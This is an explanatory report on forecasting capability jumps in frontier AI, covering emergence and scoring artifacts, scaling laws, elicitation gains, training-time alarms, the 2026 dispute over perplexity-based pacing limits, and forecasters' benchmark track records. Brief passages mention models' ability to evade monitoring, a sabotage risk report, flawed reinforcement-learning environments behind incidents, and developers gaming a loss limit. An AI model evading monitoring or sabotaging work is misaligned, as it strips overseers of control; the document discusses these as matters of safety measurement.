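# Anticipating capability jumps in frontier AI: the record of forecasts and warnings

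## What does it mean to anticipate a capability jump?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Most are language models, which learn to predict text from very large collections of it and can then answer questions, write software or carry out long tasks with the help of tools. Each new model can do some things its predecessors could not. The companies that build the models, outside evaluators, governments and forecasters try to predict these new abilities because precautions take time. A hospital may need months to replace vulnerable software, and a legislature may need years to pass a law.

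Much of the improvement in AI models is gradual, and people can plan for it by extending past trends. A *capability jump* is a gain in what the models can do that is clearly larger, or comes clearly earlier, than the existing trend implied. Anticipating a jump means giving a usable warning before the ability arrives.

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts measures such breaks by how many years of progress at the old rate would have produced the same gain. Its example is a 2007 advance in computer chess, which was worth a bit over five years. Very large breaks seem to be rare. The group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) searched the history of technology and found ten events worth more than a century of earlier progress on some interesting measure, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. These measurements depend on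 the baseline. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* generally takes the earlier rate to be either linear or exponential. The choice calls for judgement, and fitting a straight line to exponential growth makes steady progress look like a series of jumps.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its tests, reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. Anthropic's risk report of that August, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called the step from the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview a "capability jump".

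### How people measure what models can do

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a score, which lets people compare models. It reaches *saturation* when models score so near the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND. A benchmark that is far too hard also can't distinguish between models, because they all score close to zero.

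The research organisation Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single score, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), to track progress for longer than any one benchmark stays useful. A model scores higher if it does well on harder benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models' scores are meaningful. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI.

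*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more concrete unit, the *50% time horizon*. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. The evaluation group METR times skilled people on software tasks, fits a curve for the model's chance of success against those times, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, and the model is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. This measure saturates too. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

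Forecasters also look at what goes into a model. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. *Scaling laws* are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute.

Companies set *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or stop. Anthropic (2025), for example, has a threshold for AI research and development, and determined in its pilot sabotage risk report that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed it. Some tests measure *uplift*, which is how much better a person performs with a model than without it. Because no test is exact, a company may leave a *safety buffer* by acting on a result somewhat short of the dangerous level.

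### Real jumps and apparent ones

A score can jump because models have really improved faster than the trend, because of the choice of scoring method, or because someone has found how to draw out an ability that an existing model already had.

The argument about scoring began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper said that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the suddenness came mainly from the choice of metric used to measure the abilities.

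Their reasoning is easiest to follow with addition. Suppose a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability $p$, and $p$ rises slowly as models grow. If the scorer demands that all $L$ digits be right, the chance of success is about $p^L$. (This treats errors in different digits as independent, which is only roughly true.) If the scorer instead counts wrong digits, the average is $L(1-p)$, which falls steadily. For a five-digit answer:

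| Chance that each digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

Each row removes exactly one wrong digit. Somebody who saw only the last column would think that the ability had appeared almost from nowhere.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family of models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The models seemed to acquire arithmetic abruptly when their answers were scored as all or nothing, but improved smoothly when the researchers counted errors in the same outputs. With more test questions, the researchers found that even the small models did better than chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and found that two all-or-nothing scores accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities others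 had claimed.

Some jumps remain even with smoother scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice exams over the course of training, using smooth scores such as the probability a model gave to the right answer. Performance still took off only once the model's general prediction error had fallen below a certain level. Jumps that do come from all-or-nothing scoring can also have real consequences. An attack on a computer system either works or fails, and a successful one does the same harm even if the attacker's error rate had been falling smoothly for years. But somebody watching a finer score might have seen the attack coming.

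Even on a smooth measure such as the time horizon, equal proportional gains can require unequal improvements in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recomputed METR's horizons for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely more difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

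A model may also have abilities that nobody has yet drawn out. *Elicitation* is the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to get a model to show what it can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example, again from arithmetic: models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. A new prompt doesn't change the model itself, so if testers find the right one a year after release, the ability seems to have appeared a year later than it did. In that case, better testing would have given more warning than any forecast.

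Testers can tell these cases apart by trying to make the jump disappear. They can rescore the old outputs with a finer measure, and give the older model the newer model's prompts and tools. They can also separate easy questions from hard ones, because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, losses on easy questions can hide gains on hard ones until the total suddenly rises. A gain that remains after these checks is a much better candidate for a real jump.

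### What a forecaster has to state

A useful forecast specifies a defined ability, a date, a probability and a way to settle the question. Without these details, nobody can ever show that a warning such as "AI will soon be dangerously good at hacking" is wrong. An invented example of a useful forecast is: "There is a 30% chance that by 30 June 2027 a publicly available model will solve at least 80% of the tasks in version 2 of a named hacking benchmark, with no more than a stated budget per task, according to the benchmark's maintainers."

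The qualifications in that sentence are needed. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, notes that a score may change when testers change the budget or the software around a model, even if the model stays the same. A new version of a benchmark can also change the size of a measured gain. For seven models that METR measured with both versions of its time-horizon tasks, Costa's fit implies that a doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponds to an increase by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one.

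Loose definitions are an even bigger problem. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of human labour. A headline about "human-level AI" could accurately use either date. But definitions are only part of the problem, because Sarma and colleagues also find substantial disagreement among people who share the same definition and data.

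### Hits, misses and lead time

Once the date has passed, a warning (or the lack of one) has one of four outcomes.

| | The ability arrived by the date | The ability did not arrive by the date |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone warned of it** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No one warned of it** | Miss | Correct silence |

Correct silence, when no one predicts an ability and it does not appear, also has to count. It is the easiest outcome to forget because nobody writes articles about it. Someone who warns of everything will never miss a jump, and only their false alarms will show that they warn indiscriminately.

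The table simplifies real cases. A forecast that looks like a false alarm may come true two years after its date. A warning can also prevent or hasten the event it describes, and Sarma and colleagues list this feedback among the limits of current forecasting. Someone must also decide how high a probability has to be to justify a warning. The threshold might be 50% for a trivial ability, but 10% or less may be ample reason to prepare for one that could kill many people, much as defence planners prepare for attacks they think unlikely.

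*Lead time* is the time between a usable warning and the arrival of the ability it concerns. How much is enough depends on what people would do with it. A week may let a company postpone a release, but it is little help to a hospital with vulnerable software. A correct warning counts as a hit in the table even if it comes too late for anyone to act on, which makes it almost useless.

Fast progress shortens lead time. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it more than triples between annual reviews. Sarma and colleagues therefore judge yearly assessments too slow if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that an institution that waits for progress to level off will have to make larger changes in less time if progress continues.

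### Scoring probabilities

Counting hits and misses is too coarse for comparing forecasters who give probabilities. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, where lower is better. It is the average, over all the forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that some model will pass a certain exam by June. If a model passes, the score is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. If none does, it is (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. A single score as bad as 0.81 is little evidence against the forecaster, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. If the forecaster makes ten such forecasts and one event happens, the average score is 0.09. If three happen, it is 0.25, which anyone could get by answering 50% every time.

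Forecasters get the best score, on average, by stating the probability they actually believe. The score doesn't account for lead time or for how much an event matters. A forecast made the night before an event counts as much as one made a year before, unless the scorer separates them.

### Who can see what

People who forecast AI have different evidence, in part because company staff can use models that the public has never seen. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, reported that Anthropic was making heavy internal use of "Model 2", which was apparently stronger than its top Mythos model, and had no plans to release it. An employee may already have observed a capability in such a model that an outsider can only forecast.

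Outside evaluators see some of this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR also received non-public information, such as how the companies used the models internally, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

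Expert panels, the public and most *superforecasters* have to work with what these organisations publish. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, usually on geopolitical questions, and researchers have also recruited them to forecast AI. The published record is late and incomplete. METR releases a time horizon only once the model is public, and the measurement typically takes at least one to two weeks. Costa's sample of 62 AI systems lacks training compute estimates for 19 of its 27 closed models, including every closed model from 2026. Of the 71 substantive measurements in the sample, 52 came from a single METR programme, so an error in that programme's tasks would affect most of the record.

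Access to a model inside the company that built it helps less than it might seem. In its August 2026 report, as quoted by Axios, Anthropic was "less confident" in its assessment of Model 2 than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests were no longer hard enough to capture increases in capability.

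## Can developers predict a model's abilities before training it?

Developers can very accurately predict a future model's *loss*, the average error it makes when predicting text, but they are much worse at predicting what the model will be able to do. If they could infer those abilities from the predicted loss, they would know which precautions to prepare before starting a frontier training run, which takes months and a great deal of money.

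### How a scaling law works

A language model reads text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, 25% gives 1.39, and 100% gives 0. The developer averages the loss over a large body of text kept out of the training data.

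In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, found that the average falls along a power law as developers add compute, data or model size. The pattern held across more than seven orders of magnitude. A common form of the law for training compute $C$ is

$$L(C) = L_\infty + aC^{-b}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The constants $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the formula to training runs.

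To fit it, the developer trains a series of small models, each with several times the compute of the last, and records their final losses. It then looks for a floor $L_\infty$ such that the loss above the floor shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in compute. On a graph with logarithmic scales, those remainders lie on a straight line, which the developer extends to the size of the planned model. An invented series shows the arithmetic:

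| Training compute (operations) | Loss | Loss above a floor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.30 | 0.80 |
| 10²¹ | 2.14 | 0.64 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the remainder. After four more increases, the remainder is 0.64 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.26, so the forecast loss for a model trained with 10²⁵ operations is 1.76. A developer who fitted a plain power law with no floor to the same runs would forecast about 1.57. The two curves differ by only about 0.01 at the middle run, but at 10²⁵ operations they differ by roughly three times the reduction in loss from the last tenfold increase in compute.

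The small runs must also follow the same recipe as the large one, with the same kind of data and with settings properly adjusted for each size. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that developers should spend most of any extra compute on larger models and comparatively little on more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. One of their fits was

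$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula attributes 0.083 of its loss to limited size and 0.163 to limited data, for a total of about 1.94. Chinchilla outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times as large and had used about the same compute. Two careful teams had fitted curves to small runs and come away with quite different advice.

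OpenAI gave the best-known demonstration of the method in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run started, and without using any partial results, it used this curve to predict the model's final loss on OpenAI's internal codebase. The actual loss was very close to the prediction.

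OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's programming ability, measured on the 164 short problems in HumanEval. This time the small models had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the success rate on each problem followed an approximate power law in training compute. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty, and its forecasts were good for most of them, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

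The method only works on problems that the small models sometimes solve, so it could forecast how much GPT-4 would improve on those problems but not whether GPT-4 would do something the small models never did. A success rate of zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI restricted the fit to problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It also left the 15 hardest problems out of the six groups.

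OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was hindsight neglect, a task in which a model must judge whether a bet was sensible from the odds, regardless of whether the bettor won. Earlier models had become worse at this task as they got larger, so extrapolating from them would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Why abilities can jump while loss falls smoothly

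Loss is an average over all the tokens a model predicts, and one ability may affect only a tiny fraction of them. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and that a model's probability for the right answer rises from 10% to 90%. Its loss on those tokens drops from 2.30 to 0.11, but its overall loss drops by only about 0.0002, too little to notice on a scaling curve.

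In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Deep Ganguli, Danny Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued that this combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities is distinctive of large models. One of their examples was three-digit addition in the GPT-3 family. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. They also stressed that these models are so open-ended that nobody can list everything a person might ask of one, which means an ability may go unnoticed until somebody thinks to test for it, possibly long after release.

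Wei and colleagues studied abilities that appeared suddenly in larger models and concluded that extrapolation from small models could not predict them. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that most of the suddenness came from all-or-nothing scoring. Their reply matters for forecasting. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all be correct, like the digits of a sum. If errors are independent, the chance of success is the per-step accuracy raised to the tenth power.

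| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all ten steps are correct |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

A developer should forecast the accuracy on each step, which changes gradually, and then calculate the chance of completing the whole task. This approach is sound within limits, and OpenAI's use of logarithms on HumanEval was similar. But the calculation magnifies any error in the forecast. A developer who expects a per-step accuracy of 0.90, plus or minus 0.05, can only predict that the model will complete between 20% and 60% of ten-step tasks. The calculation also makes the strong assumption that success on one step doesn't affect success on the others. An agent that checks its own work may fix a bad step, while in other tasks an early mistake ruins everything after it.

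A weak model's ability is also hard to measure. A model with a per-step accuracy of 0.3 completes the ten-step task about once in 170,000 attempts, so a tester who runs it a thousand times will probably record zero, the same score as a model with no ability. To tell the two apart, testers have to know what the steps are and score them separately. This is easy for the digits of a sum but much harder for finding an unknown software flaw, because people can usually identify the useful steps only after someone has found the flaw.

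Tracking the probability a model gives the correct answer, instead of whether it answers correctly, does not always make its score easier to predict. A model that gives the correct option in a multiple-choice question a 30% probability and the most likely wrong option 25% will answer correctly. If a later model gives the correct option 40% and that wrong option 45%, it will answer incorrectly, even though it gives the correct option a higher probability than the earlier model did. To forecast the score, a developer would also have to forecast the probabilities of the wrong options.

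The suddenness still matters to users, who usually need the whole answer to be correct. A proof with one false line in ten, for example, is invalid. Schaeffer and colleagues gave good reasons to think that many sudden rises are foreseeable in principle, but they did not show that developers know which finer-grained score to track.

### Forecasting from models that already exist

Training a series of small models for every forecast is expensive, and outsiders can seldom do it. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used about 100 public models instead. They found that a few underlying factors accounted for nearly all the differences between the models' scores on standard benchmarks. Within each family of models, those factors rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, though some families gained more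 ability from the same compute. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict a model's score on a harder task from these factors.

Their curves predicted the performance of stronger models, which they had not used to fit them, with smaller errors than curves based on compute or model size alone. Several abilities that others had described as emergent followed the S-curve, and the researchers could predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler tests of weaker models. However, fitting an S-curve requires some data from the point where it begins to bend, because if every existing model scores zero on a task, many different curves fit equally well.

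In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2024) took models that did no better than chance on a task and trained them further on examples of it (*fine-tuning*). Fine-tuned models begin to succeed at a smaller size than ordinary ones. By varying the number of examples and fitting a curve to the results, the researchers estimated the size at which models would succeed with only a few examples in the prompt. They tested the method on four benchmarks where larger models had already shown the ability. In some cases, it correctly predicted the ability in models with up to four times as much training compute. This is a much shorter extrapolation than the thousandfold one for HumanEval, but the method covers tasks that OpenAI's had to leave out.

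In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods of forecasting AI agents' benchmark scores. They tested the methods on 38 past models, fitting each method to older models and checking it against newer ones. For their main forecast, they used a model's release date to predict its rating in head-to-head comparisons judged by people, then used that rating to predict its benchmark score. One of the benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They predicted that at the beginning of 2026, agents with little elicitation (work to draw out a model's abilities) would score 54% and the best agents would score 87%.

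The best published score at that point was 80.9%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, so the forecast for the best agents was about six percentage points too high. Faulty tests may explain part of that gap, since OpenAI reported in February 2026 that many of the benchmark problems its models still failed had them. The forecast for simple agents was about 20 points too low. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 74% in the plain agent program that the benchmark's maintainers use to compare models. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for recent gains from letting models reason for longer, and might therefore be too conservative.

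Outsiders who want to base forecasts on compute have very little data. Only seven of the 62 systems in Costa's audit have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon, and none of the seven is an open-weight model (one that anybody can download). Costa notes that a forecaster who draws a line through the seven points cannot tell from it whether compute, data, better algorithms or a change in testing produced the improvement.

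### Watching for an ability during training

A developer who cannot predict an ability before training may still get some warning during the run. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) scores forecasters that watch a training run and may raise one alarm. Howe measures how far in advance of the ability the alarm comes. To qualify, a forecaster must raise an alarm on no more than 5% of runs where the ability never appears.

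The language-model experiments tested *induction*, the ability to detect that a sequence has begun to repeat and copy what came next the first time. Earlier research had shown that a model first develops a component that attends to the previous token, and that induction builds on it. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting point, with an alarm that went off when this component reached a fixed strength. The models acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm typically came 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the training needed to acquire induction. The best possible alarm based on the training loss ranked the models equally well, but gave only 50 steps of warning, when the ability was already emerging.

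To measure false alarms, Howe built models that were blocked from learning induction, either because their training data contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. A rule based on the precursor alone raised no false alarms in these models. Howe then designed an artificial language in which the precursor was useful for something else, and there the same rule raised a false alarm on all ten blocked models. A stricter rule, which also required early signs of the behaviour itself, raised none. Across the study, the appropriate rule gave no false alarms on 33 blocked runs. That is encouraging, but with only 33 runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9% at the 95% confidence level.

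The length of the warning also depended on the training settings. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, the gap between precursor and ability more than doubled. The ratio between their timings varied less, with induction appearing at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off. Howe set a range around that figure before testing it on five new runs at another learning rate, and all five fell within the range.

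Howe worked on a very small scale, training two-layer language models on artificial languages, and the whole project needed only one consumer graphics card. The public models that Howe checked for the same order of events had at most about a billion parameters. Howe acknowledges that a frontier developer would face obstacles beyond size. Nobody knows the precursors of most worrying abilities, and a company trains its largest model once, with no blocked copies for comparison. Even if the 15% figure carried over to a three-month run, it would give about two weeks' notice.

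### Gains that come after pretraining

The methods above mostly concern *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers can later improve the model a great deal without repeating that stage. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed such improvements, including better prompts, access to tools, software that lets a model work as an agent, and ways of choosing the best of several answers.

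They expressed each gain as the extra training compute that would have raised the score by the same amount. Most of the techniques they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some were worth more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning, where a technique required it, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The estimates came from published results on particular benchmarks, not from new experiments, so they don't justify multiplying the gains together or assuming that a technique helps equally everywhere. They still show that a forecast can be badly wrong if it assumes people will keep using models as they do now. Companies try to allow for this with safety buffers, but to choose a buffer's size they have to forecast how much later elicitation will add.

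Reasoning training made the gap much wider in late 2024. OpenAI previewed its o1 model that September and announced o3 in December. It trained both by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The models learned to work through a problem at length before replying. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that with one attempt at each problem on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics exam, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12% and o1 solved 74%.

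A scaling law for pretraining could not have predicted o1's performance. OpenAI had another curve that might have helped, because o1's accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning compute and more time spent thinking. OpenAI's staff could extend that curve, but people outside the company did not learn of it until OpenAI announced the model. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

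### The argument over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed bringing loss back to the centre of forecasting and safety policy. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the *log-perplexity* of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured once more on code from its own codebase. Log-perplexity is another name for loss. Perplexity itself is the exponential of the loss, and a perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki matches levels of loss with the abilities that appeared there:

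| Log-perplexity | Models | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.80 | OpenAI's recent models | Transformative results in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Future models | Further transformative abilities, which Pachocki cannot name |

Pachocki expects something important to happen in the loss range in the final row, but he does not know what it will be and adds that developers may not be testing for it yet. He also writes that it was not clear in advance that the earlier abilities would appear at the levels they did. He proposes that companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and that none of them cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a specified milestone.

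Developers may get little warning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The log-perplexity of its released models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a log-perplexity of about 0.76. A company at that level would need roughly three years to reach Pachocki's range at the earlier rate, but only five or six months at the later one.

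Extending the old trend line in January 2026 would have given a badly wrong forecast, and the new line covers less than a year. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI's own contributions. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027. Scaling laws would then be of limited use, because they assume the training recipe stays the same.

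Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected its loss measurements for the change. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so such a change can alter the loss even when the model is no better or worse. Mowshowitz also questions whether lower perplexity caused the advance in mathematics, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time.

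Comparing models from different companies is harder still, but possible. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data, using OpenAI's way of dividing text into tokens, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring loss per byte of text instead, so that results would not depend on how text is divided into tokens.

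Anthropic's reply came on 4 December from Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now the company's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. His main objection to using it as a limit is that it does not register reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports the figures he used, which set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal capabilities index, the AECI:

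| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Loss hardly changed between GPT-4o and o3, while the capability score rose by 22 points. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Kaplan found the same pattern at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. But GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher, and both lacked o1's reasoning training. Loss seems to be informative only for comparing models that had similar training after pretraining, and can mislead otherwise.

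Mowshowitz observes that the loss of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. The acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024 falls within that period. A forecaster who relied on pretraining loss would have expected the slowest progress just as overall capability was speeding up. OpenAI itself had listed the failure to count advances outside pretraining as a weakness of perplexity, and noted that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its loss.

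Kaplan also argues that companies could manipulate the measure. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports his view that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse while the model remained just as capable, with almost no downside. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to any token that contains Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily catch that trick but might miss a subtler one.

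A limit on pretraining might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues think further training alone could plausibly turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. They still support OpenAI's proposal because they expect it to slow development somewhat and think companies could add other limits later.

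Besides loss, Kaplan would track the capabilities of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These cover much of what loss doesn't measure. But a developer can test a finished model only after training it, whereas it can forecast a large model's loss from small runs before committing to the large one.

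## How accurate have expert panels and forecasters been on benchmark scores?

Expert panels and superforecasters have usually underestimated how well AI models would score on benchmarks. The largest errors were in mathematics and programming, where models sometimes reached a score years before the panel expected. The main exception is a survey of 421 volunteers, whose median forecasts for the end of 2025 were close to the actual scores on most of its five benchmarks. Few of these forecasters could extrapolate from small training runs, as a developer can, so they mostly relied on published scores and past trends.

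### The first contests

In August 2021, the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, with a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, tested language models. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems with no answer choices, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level.

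Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*. When the contest opened, the best MATH score was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best system scored about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of their probability distributions. They had not expected the best MATH score to pass 50% until 2025, and even that forecast had seemed surprisingly high to Steinhardt. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on a video-recognition benchmark and somewhat slower on recognising images altered to fool the system.

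The MATH record came from the Minerva system, whose developers published its result on the day the question closed. If they had published it a day later, the 2022 forecast would have looked much more accurate, although AI would have been just as good at mathematics.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a bad job. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to forecast MATH for 2026 using software without that limit, and the group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3%. A reader of Steinhardt's post pointed to an older language benchmark, LAMBADA, on which the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Forecasters who looked up a few such histories would have had reason to allow for a much higher MATH score.

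Some forecasters did better in the next round. In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. He reported in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. He judged that forecasters on another site, Metaculus, had done slightly better than he had. Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two techniques already published at the time would have given 74.2%.

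The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, was much larger. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics made forecasts and then tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared those answers with the forecasts. Experts had given the actual result on MATH a probability of 21.4%, and superforecasters had given it 9.3%. The corresponding figures were 25% and 7.2% for MMLU, and 43.5% and 20.1% for QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test.

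These percentages seem to be the chances each group gave of a score at least as high as the actual one. Over many questions, an unbiased panel would average 50%. On these three, the experts averaged 30% and the superforecasters 12%, so both groups forecast too low. For a dangerous ability, though, even the experts' 21% would have been a usable warning.

According to Steinhardt, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance in the first stage that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, because they had failed to anticipate Minerva, which raised the record to 50% in summer 2022. The experts did better, but Steinhardt notes that some may have heard about Minerva before making their forecasts.

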